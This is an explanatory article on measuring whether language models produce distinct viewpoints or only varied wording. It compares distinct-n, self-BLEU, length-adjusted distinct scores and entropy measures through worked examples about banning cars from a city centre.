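# Measuring whether a language model represents distinct viewpoints or only varies its wording

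## What it means to represent distinct viewpoints

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Many of the questions people ask these models have no agreed answer, such as whether hunting should be legal or how much a city should restrict traffic. Researchers also use the models as stand-ins for people, to produce mock survey answers or run simulated focus groups. The range of positions in the answers matters in both cases. Yao (2026) observes in *More Is Not More* that a simulated focus group has little value when all its members have the same worry and reach the same conclusion, even if they phrase them differently.

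The range of viewpoints a model represents is hard to measure because the model can express one position in many ways. Counting different texts may therefore measure only how much the wording varies.

### Wording, content and viewpoint

Suppose someone asks a model whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Five answers that people might give are:

1. Ban cars, for clean air.
2. Ban cars, for safety.
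3. Do not ban cars, because shops would lose trade.
4. Do not ban cars, for the sake of freedom of movement.
5. Ban cars, with exemptions for residents.

A viewpoint is a position on a contested question that one person could hold and another could reject, regardless of how it is worded. Wording is the choice of words and sentence structure. "Keep cars out so that people can breathe" and "The air would be cleaner without traffic, so ban it" are two wordings of the same viewpoint, that cars should be banned to make the air cleaner.

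Two responses can differ in content but express the same viewpoint. For example, one may mention asthma and another the soot on the cathedral. A reader learns something different from each, but both support a ban because it would make the air cleaner.

Most of the research literature distinguishes only wording (often called "form") from content. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies to a given remark. Every set had to vary in wording, but only half had to vary in content. In reply to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set offered "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more replies with much the same meaning. Another included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?". Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but they could not be separated using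 distinct-n, a popular measure that divides the number of different word sequences by the total number. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) still found little agreement between measures of form and measures of content.

Current models use a varied vocabulary. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, compared models with human texts on a standard index of vocabulary range, and the models scored higher in all 72 pairings of model and text type. For email, where text lengths were most comparable, the human texts averaged 101.5 and the models between 107.3 and 149.8. Mistral Large ranked in the middle for vocabulary range but still kept opening its texts in the same way.

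To get from content to viewpoints, Yao had a language model extract from each response the statements that express a judgement, stance or value claim others could agree or disagree with, and discard facts, practical advice and hedging. People who checked 398 of the extracted statements accepted 98.2% of them as opinions, but this check did not test whether two statements express the same opinion.

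Whether two viewpoints count as distinct also depends on how finely we record them. Viewpoints 1 and 2 both favour a ban, so a pollster who recorded only "for" or "against" would merge them. They should be kept apart because a person who wants clean air could let electric cars back in, while a person who wants safe streets could not. In *How Different, or Different How?*, Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026) illustrate how much a single score hides, using 364 viewpoints on animal hunting from a debating website. A for-or-against scale sorts these into five levels. Recording a stance (against, neutral or for) on each of five concepts allows 3⁵ = 243 profiles, of which 35 occurred in the collection.

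The three researchers then built a dialogue system that showed each of 63 participants five viewpoints, selected by score for some participants and by profile for the rest. Selection by profile covered an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible pairings of concept and stance, compared with 11.0 for selection by score, partly because it was designed to favor novelty in the same pairings that the researchers later counted. It did not clearly improve understanding. When participants were asked to reconstruct a viewpoint, they got 48.7% of its stances right under selection by profile and 43.9% under selection by score, a difference well within the margin of error.

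There is also no natural limit to how finely viewpoints can be divided. Safety for children and safety for cyclists could count as two viewpoints, and if the division continues, every response would count as its own viewpoint. The list of five above separates viewpoints by stance and main reason or condition, and a different choice would change every number calculated from it.

### Why one question yields many texts

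A language model does not produce a response in one go. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words: "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

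P(y | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × P(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) × …

If the software always took the likeliest token, the same prompt should give the same text every time. In practice it usually draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "the" follows in about a third of the runs, and everything after it may go differently. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each token a raw score *u*, and the probability of token *i* is

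pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where τ is the temperature. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

Commercial services return varying texts for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the top token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can alter the output.

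This randomness operates on tokens rather than viewpoints, and many token sequences can express the same view, such as "ban cars, for clean air". Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature and similar settings mostly change the form of a text. In a more recent experiment with seven chat models and 100 open-ended questions, Yao similarly found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on how far apart the extracted opinions were. Assigning the model an occupation in one sentence ("You are an elementary school teacher") had about 2.5 times as much effect as the best of four simple techniques, one of which was raising the temperature. Yao tested only that one temperature increase, so the result doesn't show what more extreme settings would do.

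### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can represent several viewpoints, and most later work has kept its names for them.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question *x*, written W(x), is the set of all reasonable answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all of them. On the car question, a single response would present clean air, safety, trade, freedom of movement and exemptions for residents.

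A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a stated population if it gives each answer as often as that population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are, the model's answers should divide in the same proportions.

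Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to adopt a given perspective on request. For example, a model told to give priority to people with limited mobility should answer in line with that priority. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a changed answer does not prove success, since the model may have moved towards a stereotype. Testing this ability requires independent evidence of what the perspective implies.

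These properties call for different data. A single response can show Overton pluralism. Measuring distributional pluralism requires a survey of the population, plus either many responses to one prompt or the model's probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Measuring steerable pluralism requires responses under a range of instructions. Success on one property is weak evidence of success on another. For example, a model that returned the same balanced overview a hundred times would do well on Overton pluralism, but a measure of variation between responses would rate it as uniform. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reports a similar pattern in current models, which tend to include several perspectives in one answer and vary little from one answer to the next.

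More variety is not always better. Dhingra notes that variation is useful in brainstorming but is an error when answering a question about the capital of France. Sorensen and colleagues concede that Overton pluralism can produce false balance if the window is badly drawn. Distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Where a population largely agrees, a model that matches it should give similar answers most of the time.

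### Four choices inside every measure

Three samples, each with ten responses to the car question, make the measures easier to compare. Each response expresses exactly one viewpoint. In Sample A, all ten responses argue for a ban for the sake of clean air, each in different words. In Samples B and C, responses that express the same viewpoint have identical wording.

| Sample | 1: ban, clean air | 2: ban, safety | 3: no ban, trade | 4: no ban, freedom | 5: ban, exemptions | Different texts |
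|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Anyone who builds a diversity measure has to make four choices, explicitly or not, and one is which unit to count. Sample A has the most texts, with ten, but they express only one viewpoint, compared with two in C and four in B. It therefore ranks first if the measure counts texts and last if it counts viewpoints. If the measure counts only bare stances, B and C tie.

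Measuring viewpoints also requires a rule for deciding whether two units are the same, or how alike they are. Under a yes-or-no rule, "ban, for clean air" is no closer to "ban, for safety" than to "no ban, for freedom of movement". A graded rule can record that the two arguments for a ban have more in common, but it requires a number for how similar they are.

The next choice is how much a viewpoint's frequency should count. Sample B has more viewpoints than C, but seven of its ten responses express the same one. The other three each express a different viewpoint, so which sample is more diverse depends on how much weight those three get. Ecologists set this weight explicitly in a family of measures called Hill numbers.

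The last choice is whether to compare the sample with anything outside it. No sample contains viewpoint 5, but this can be detected only by comparing the responses with a reference list of viewpoints, as viewpoint coverage scores do. When the reference is a population, a more even spread of viewpoints is not necessarily better. If residents held viewpoints 1 to 4 in the proportions 70, 10, 10 and 10, Sample B would match them exactly, and the balanced Sample C would misrepresent them. The choice of population also matters. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' views still reproduces the overall 50–50 split.

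The unit, the likeness rule and the weight for frequency have close counterparts in a scheme from technology policy. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, looked at how ecology, economics and other fields use the word "diversity" and found combinations of the same three properties. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the elements are spread across them. Disparity is how much the categories differ. Diversity increases with each of these, other things being equal.

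Stirling's main warning is that variety, balance and disparity depend on each other. Counting categories requires first deciding how different things must be to count as separate categories. A community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, even though it has more species. Disparity alone also misleads. An electricity supply that draws 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an even mix of three similar ones. Stirling doubted that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way. He still proposed a formula, and later critics found flaws in it.

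Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to language technology in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*. Among papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title, they found 188 that quantified diversity, using about 80 different measures under more than 100 names. Over 40 of the measures fit Stirling's components, and the survey sorts them into seven families.

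| Family | What its measures compute | Component | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | Number of categories | Variety | 78 |
| Balance | Evenness alone | Balance | 3 |
| Entropy | Uncertainty over which category comes up | Variety and balance | 21 |
| Other mixed measures | Indices from other fields, such as Simpson's | Variety and balance | 3 |
| Average pairwise distance | Mean difference or likeness between pairs | Disparity | 52 |
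| Volume | Space that a set of vectors encloses | Disparity | 3 |
| Other distance measures | Sums, extremes and the like | Disparity | 7 |

The survey found almost no measures of balance alone and none that combine disparity with variety or balance, although ecologists have had such measures for years.

The measures in this table do not necessarily measure viewpoints. The richness family includes the number of languages in a dataset and the number of different word sequences in a text. Self-BLEU, which averages the word overlap between responses, belongs with the pairwise distances because it treats every response as its own category, so Sample A has ten categories under it. Of the 188 papers, 119 measured properties of the text itself, such as its words, its sentence structures or its meaning.

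Another 42 measures fit none of Stirling's components. Some compare a sample with a reference set, and Estève and colleagues wonder whether these capture diversity or merely difference. That comparison is often what one wants when measuring viewpoints, as the missing viewpoint 5 shows. The largest group outside the scheme, with 43 papers, divides the number of different items by the total number. Distinct-n is the best-known member. Such a score can fall while the number of different words rises. A text with 8 different words out of 10 scores 0.8, but a text with 12 out of 20 scores 0.6.

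## Counting words: distinct-n and self-BLEU

Distinct-n and self-BLEU use only the words of the responses. Researchers designed both to detect repetitive text generators, and both do this well. But they are flawed measures of viewpoints because their scores respond to changes in wording whether or not the position also changes.

### Origins and formulas

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-n while working on chatbots that gave dull replies. Only 0.45% of the film subtitles in their training data contained "I don't know", yet four stock phrases, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of a standard model's replies. The score for such a set of replies is

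distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

Distinct-1 counts single words and distinct-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues divided both counts by the number of words; the formula above is the version now in general use. On Twitter messages, their new method of choosing replies raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. An older system based on machine translation scored 0.351, but human judges preferred the new method's replies.

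*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a software platform for comparing text generators, introduced self-BLEU. Many generators at the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces texts and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. GANs are prone to mode collapse, where the generator produces a single text or a small set of near-copies.

To detect this, Zhu and colleagues adapted BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with human reference translations. For each sequence length n up to a limit N, pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, multiplied by a penalty b that lowers the score of candidates shorter than the references:

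BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Self-BLEU treats each text *s* in a set *S* as the candidate and all the others as references, then takes the average. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula as

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, S without s)

A lower self-BLEU means less overlap, which researchers read as more diversity. Zhu and colleagues trained several generators on image captions. With N = 4, a conventionally trained model scored 0.58 and a GAN called LeakGAN scored 0.85, and they took LeakGAN's higher score as a sign of more serious mode collapse. The choice of N can change the ranking. RankGAN had a higher self-BLEU than TextGAN with N = 2 (0.959 against 0.942) but a lower one with N = 3 (0.882 against 0.931).

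### How one viewpoint can outscore two

Li and colleagues already noted in a footnote that adding another diversity technique to their own produced more variety in vocabulary but not in meaning, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

The car question shows how misleading the scores can be. The first pair of responses below expresses one viewpoint in two wordings, and the second pair expresses two opposed viewpoints.

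| Pair of responses | Viewpoints | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban cars downtown" and "The centre ought to be vehicle-free" | 1 | 9/9 = 1.0 | 7/7 = 1.0 | 0 |
| "Cars should be allowed downtown" and "Cars should be banned downtown" | 2 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the second pair, four of the five words in each sentence also occur in the other, so p₁ = 0.8. Two of the four word pairs do ("cars should" and "should be"), so p₂ = 0.5. The sentences are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 in both directions. The first pair has no words in common and scores 0. All three scores rate the pair with one viewpoint as more diverse, because a single word can reverse a position and two statements of the same position may share no words.

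The same thing happens with Samples A, B and C from the previous section. Suppose every response has six different words, and different texts share no words. Sample A, with ten wordings of one viewpoint, has a distinct-1 of 60/60 = 1.0. Sample B has four different texts, so its distinct-1 is 24/60 = 0.4, and Sample C has two, so its distinct-1 is 12/60 = 0.2. Self-BLEU is 0 for A, 0.7 for B (seven responses have exact copies and three share nothing with the rest) and 1.0 for C. Both measures rank A as the most diverse, although it has the fewest viewpoints. Real sentences share common words such as "the", which would reduce the gaps.

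*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* gives an example from model output, where the task was to write sentences containing the words "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". One set of four sentences included a couple who left the dog at home. Another mostly reworded the statement that a couple walks their dog in the park every morning or evening. The reworded set scored 0.593 on 1 minus self-BLEU, where higher means more diverse, and the more varied set scored 0.486.

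### Correcting for length

Distinct-n tends to fall as a text grows, because a larger share of its words are repeats. Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words so as not to favour long replies. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that this overcorrects and penalises long replies. Psychologists studying children's speech had found decades earlier that the same ratio fell as a child said more.

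Liu and colleagues proposed dividing by the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length. Let N be the number of different words in the set, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. If every word in the vocabulary is equally likely, the chance that a given word never comes up in C draws is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The expected number of different words is therefore V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C], and the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is

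EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

With a vocabulary of 30,522, a text of 3,052 words drawn in this way would contain about 2,900 different words, giving a distinct-1 of 0.95. A text ten times as long would contain about 19,300, giving a distinct-1 of 0.63. The words in both texts come from the same source, and EAD is about 1 for both.

To test the adjustment, Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue systems. Two systems had the same distinct-1, although one wrote replies about 15% longer on average. That system had the higher EAD, and the workers also rated it more diverse. Across all ten systems, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on a dataset of everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. EAD still fell with length on Twitter data, probably because the character limit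 makes people pack more into each message.

The adjustment doesn't help measure viewpoints, because EAD depends only on the number of different words, the total number of words and the vocabulary size, none of which reflects meaning. For the two pairs of sentences about cars, EAD is 1.00 and 0.60, the same as distinct-1 to two decimal places. When two sets have the same total length, EAD ranks them the same way as distinct-1, because it divides both counts of different words by the same number.

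Sometimes no adjustment for length can produce a single ranking, because the ranking depends on how much text one examines. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate 1,186 users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. They measured vocabulary diversity with a logarithmic version of distinct-1 that is less sensitive to length. The models scored higher than the real users over small numbers of tweets, especially when imitating Democrats and Republicans, but lower over large numbers. The models used varied words within a few tweets but reused the same vocabulary across many.

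### Tevet and Berant's tests

According to *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), Tevet and Berant were the first to test diversity measures systematically. They produced sets of responses whose diversity they controlled, then checked how well each measure recovered the level they had set. They used three tasks: writing the last sentence of a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a sentence from its first three words.

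In the decoding test, language models produced sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. At a temperature of 0.25, most of the endings to a story about a fire next door were "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings included "It turned out to be a mechanic." Tevet and Berant calculated Spearman's rank correlation between temperature and each measure, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

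The content test used the crowdworkers' sets described in the previous section. Each worker first wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times. For each task, this gave 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low. Other workers rated the diversity of the sets from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

The table compares distinct-n, averaged over sequences of one to five words, with the human ratings and with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into embeddings so that software can compare their meanings.

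| Test | Task | Distinct-n | Sentence-BERT | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Story ending | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Decoding | Reply | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Decoding | Sentence completion | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Content | Story ending | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Content | Reply | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Content | Sentence completion | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than the human raters did, but it was much worse than they were on the content test. The sets in that test fall into only two classes, so even a measure that separated them perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.87 if it gave every set a different score. The human raters came close to this on story endings.

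Tevet and Berant also calculated how often each measure would classify a set correctly with the best possible cut-off, where guessing gives about 50%. Distinct-n was right 77%, 67% and 68% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 95%, 81% and 89% for human raters. They did not test self-BLEU, but a similar measure, which averages the overlap of word sequences over all pairs of responses, did about as badly as distinct-n, with correlations of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.36.

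Using the same procedure, Tevet and Berant built a larger dataset, McDiv, with about 6,000 sets. On the full dataset, distinct-n correlated with content diversity at 0.48 to 0.53. The workers had tried to vary their wording in every set, but the sets with more varied content still tended to contain more varied words.

To remove this effect, Tevet and Berant selected about 3,000 of the sets, which they named McDiv nuggets. They sorted the sets for each task by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40 and drew equal numbers of high-content and low-content sets from each group. The correlation between distinct-n and content is therefore zero by design and is not evidence against the measure. The subset is useful for testing how well other methods do when differences in wording don't indicate differences in content. Sentence-BERT still reached 0.63, 0.53 and 0.73. Human raters reached 0.78,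 0.70 and 0.84 in a sample of 200 sets per task.

These experiments test for differences in content, which are not always differences in viewpoint. Two endings to a story can differ completely without either taking a position that anyone would dispute. The experiments show that distinct-n is a weak measure of diversity in content, but they don't show how well it would work on sets of opinions.

### Later tests with newer models

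All the models in Tevet and Berant's tests date from 2020 or earlier. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used McDiv to test a new measure, based on how hard each response is for a language model to predict given the other responses. On sentence completion, the new measure classified 84.6% of the sets correctly, compared with 74.6% for distinct-n and 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. Using a much larger language model did not close the gap with Sentence-BERT. Khoriaty and colleagues took the scores for the two older measures from Tevet and Berant's published data, so their study does not independently replicate the earlier results.

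They also found that the responses workers chose to rephrase were often unusually dramatic, and language models assign such text a lower probability. This flaw in the dataset mainly affects measures that rely on those probabilities, and has much less effect on word counts.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* comes closer to a replication with newer models. GPT-4-turbo, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1-8B wrote sets of four sentences containing given everyday words. Some sets were fluent, including ones with added paraphrases, and others were deliberately corrupted with nonsensical content or shuffled words. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the diversity of each set, and the researchers checked how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. The ranges below cover the three models that wrote the sentences.

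| Measure | All sets | Fluent sets | Corrupted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, N = 3 | 48–53% | 67–74% | 28–40% |
| Distinct-4 | 62–69% | 56–62% | 66–79% |
| Average embedding similarity | 72–80% | 72–74% | 70–87% |

Overall, self-BLEU did no better than chance, but that average combines a fair result on fluent text with a very poor one on corrupted text. The fluent result is more relevant because current models rarely write scrambled sentences. On fluent sets, self-BLEU did about as well as average embedding similarity. Other embedding measures did better, agreeing with GPT-4o on up to 80% of fluent pairs. GPT-4o's ratings are an imperfect standard, since five trained annotators agreed with 80.6% of its choices on average.

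Paraphrasing hardly changed distinct-4 scores. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, the average was 93.0 out of 100 on ordinary sets and 89.9 on sets in which three of the four sentences were versions of the same sentence. Shuffling all the words raised the average to 99.9.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found the same ceiling effect when it compared word-sequence measures, embeddings and ratings by a language model on 5,809 sets of ten creative responses. The word-sequence scores were already near their maximum for sets that the rating model placed at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, whereas embedding distance kept rising across all five levels. The word-sequence scores could therefore separate very repetitive sets from moderately varied ones, but not moderate from high variety. On individual sets, their correlation with the model's ratings was only about 0.4.

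The difference between words and meanings matters in practice when developers train a model to score well on a diversity measure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for good responses that differ in meaning, as judged by a classifier. Rewarding new four-word sequences instead produced general responses of about the same quality but with significantly less variety in meaning. In competition mathematics, rewarding new word sequences gave less accurate answers than training with no diversity reward.

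### What word counts are good for

Researchers still use these measures, even in work on values. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports EAD and three meaning-based measures for 15 tasks, one of which concerns value pluralism.

One reason is that distinct-n takes little computation, since it needs a single pass through the text and no additional model. Self-BLEU takes far more for large sets because it compares every response with every other. Ten responses require 90 comparisons, and a thousand require 999,000. The results are also easy to reproduce if researchers state how they split the text into words and whether they pooled the responses. *Diversifying Question Generation over Knowledge Base via External Natural Questions* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that some studies calculate distinct-n within each text and others over all texts together.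 Scores that depend on a language model can change when the model does. Khoriaty and colleagues' score ranked a coherent test set above an incoherent one with GPT-2, but below it with Qwen2.5-3B.

A better reason is that new content usually brings new words. Tevet and Berant considered it almost impossible to vary content without varying form, although the reverse is easy. In some tasks, word counts do as well as embeddings. When models explained why statements such as "A shark interviews a fish" make no sense, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on 77.3% of pairs and the best embedding measure on 77.4%.

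Word counts can also be adequate for comparing methods or stages of training, where errors on individual sets partly average out. *One Model, Many Modes* reached the same conclusions about which methods produce more diverse output with every family of measures it used. Khoriaty and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through the training stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. EAD, Sentence-BERT and their own measure all showed the same loss of diversity.

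Varied wording is sometimes the goal. Guo and colleagues wanted several phrasings of one question, such as which currency a country uses, and would have considered a change of meaning an error. They still rejected distinct-n, which they regard as a measure of duplication, and instead counted the words that differ between pairs of questions.

If each response expresses one viewpoint and identical texts express the same one, a sample cannot contain more viewpoints than different texts. Sample C has two different texts, so the limit is two, which is also the correct number of viewpoints. For Sample A, the limit is ten, but the correct number is one.

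## Entropy of tokens and of whole responses

Counting different texts ignores how often each one occurs. Entropy accounts for frequency, and researchers use it to describe the variation in both a model's next token and its whole response. Neither token entropy nor response entropy measures viewpoints directly, but response entropy sets an upper limit on how much viewpoints can vary across responses.

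### Definitions and estimates

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. If each outcome *z* has probability q(z), the entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ q(z) × log₂ q(z)

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a draw from eight equally likely options has 3, and a draw with a certain outcome has 0. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

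Token entropy is the entropy of the next token given everything before it. If four words could follow "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the token entropy is 1.75 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four words. Researchers usually average token entropy over all positions in a response. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that this average takes little compute, because it needs only one response and no comparison between responses. But it does require the model's probabilities, which can't be determined from the text alone.

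Response entropy is the entropy of the complete response Y to a prompt *x*:

H(Y | x) = −Σ P(y | x) × log₂ P(y | x)

The sum covers every text the model could produce, which is far too many to list. One way to estimate it is to sample many responses and use each text's share of the sample as its probability. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) notes that these shares approach the true probabilities as the sample grows. For long responses, however, no realistic sample is large enough. If 100 responses are all different, the estimate is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, however many other texts the model could have written.

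The model's probabilities allow a better estimate. Response entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, so one can add up the token entropies for each sampled response and average the totals. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, show that this estimate is unbiased. Averaging −log₂ P(y | x) over the sampled responses takes less computation, since it uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, but they warn that a small sample misses rare tokens and gives too low a value.

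Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, added up token entropies for stories by an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-12B and got the equivalent of about 1,290 bits per story. They had 100 stories for each prompt, so an entropy estimate based on counting identical texts could not have exceeded log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

### Why response entropy is an upper limit

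Let V be the viewpoint that response Y expresses. The joint entropy of Y and V splits in two ways under the chain rule, a standard result that *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) restates:

H(Y, V) = H(Y) + H(V | Y) = H(V) + H(Y | V)

The term H(V | Y) is the uncertainty about the viewpoint that remains after reading the response. If each response clearly expresses exactly one viewpoint, nothing remains uncertain and this term is 0. Therefore

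H(Y) = H(V) + H(Y | V)

Response entropy is the sum of viewpoint entropy, H(V), and the uncertainty over the text once the viewpoint is known, H(Y | V). The second term includes differences in wording and differences in content that don't change the viewpoint.

For the three samples of answers to the car question, treating each share of the sample as a probability gives these values in bits:

| Sample | Response entropy H(Y) | Viewpoint entropy H(V) | Remainder H(Y given V) |
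|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten wordings of one viewpoint | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| B: four viewpoints, split 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0 |
| C: two viewpoints, split 5, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Sample A has ten equally common texts, so its response entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Sample B's response entropy is −0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 1.36 bits.

Viewpoint entropy cannot exceed response entropy, because H(Y | V) cannot be negative. A low response entropy therefore rules out a wide spread of viewpoints across responses, but a high one is compatible with any spread, including none. The two entropies can also move in opposite directions. From Sample A to Sample C, response entropy falls by 2.32 bits while viewpoint entropy rises by 1 bit.

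The limit depends on the assumption that responses are clear. Suppose a model always returns the same vague sentence, and half its readers take it as support for a ban and half as opposition. Response entropy is 0, but the readers' interpretations have an entropy of 1 bit.

The chain rule works for any property that the text determines. Cheng and colleagues used it to separate uncertainty over a response's length from uncertainty over its content. Length is easy to count, but to separate out viewpoints, someone or something must first sort the responses by position. Semantic entropy partly does this by grouping responses by meaning before measuring entropy. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) recommends this kind of grouping because entropy over token sequences is high even when the sequences are paraphrases.

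### Why average token entropy is a weaker guide

Averaging token entropy over a response gives every token the same weight, although a single token may determine the viewpoint. A model might answer the car question with "Yes" or "No", each with probability 0.5, and then complete a fixed 50-token argument for that answer. Its response entropy is 1 bit, all of which is viewpoint entropy, but its average token entropy is 0.02 bits. Another model might always argue for clean air but choose between two equally likely synonyms at ten of its 50 token positions. Its average token entropy is 0.2 bits, ten times the first model's, but its viewpoint entropy is 0.

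Actual token entropies are similarly uneven. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B produced while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which can send the reasoning in a new direction. Many of the low-entropy tokens completed a word or a formula.

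Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, found that token entropy and the variety of strategies can move in opposite directions during training. They collected phrases that guide a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of how often each group occurred. As several models trained on mathematics, the entropy of routine tokens fell sharply while the entropy of these phrases rose, steadily in Qwen models and after an initial dip in Llama. Token entropy alone would have suggested that the models were exploring less. Strategies in mathematics are not viewpoints, but in both cases a few tokens determine the choice and many others follow from it.

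Response length is another problem, because the uncertainty at each token adds up over the whole response. Yang and colleagues convert average token entropy into a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues found that instruction tuning cut Gemma's branching factor for stories from 8.7 to 2.2, but response entropy rose by 29% because the tuned model wrote much longer stories.

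Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, separates the model's certainty at each step from the variety of tokens across a text. The calculation uses collision probability, the chance that two independent draws produce the same token, which is the sum of the squared token probabilities. Take a set of contexts, each consisting of all the text before some position, and average the next-token probabilities over them. The collision probability of this average is

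C = W − D

W is the average collision probability within a context, and it is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of each next token. D measures the variation between contexts as the variance of each token's probability across contexts, summed over all tokens. The formula holds because the square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance.

Suppose a model always continues with "air" in one context and always with "trade" in another. Neither context leaves any uncertainty, so W = 1. Each word has probability 1 in one context and 0 in the other, so its variance is 0.25, and summing over the two words gives D = 0.5. The collision probability of the average distribution is therefore W − D = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin, even though token entropy is 0 in both contexts.

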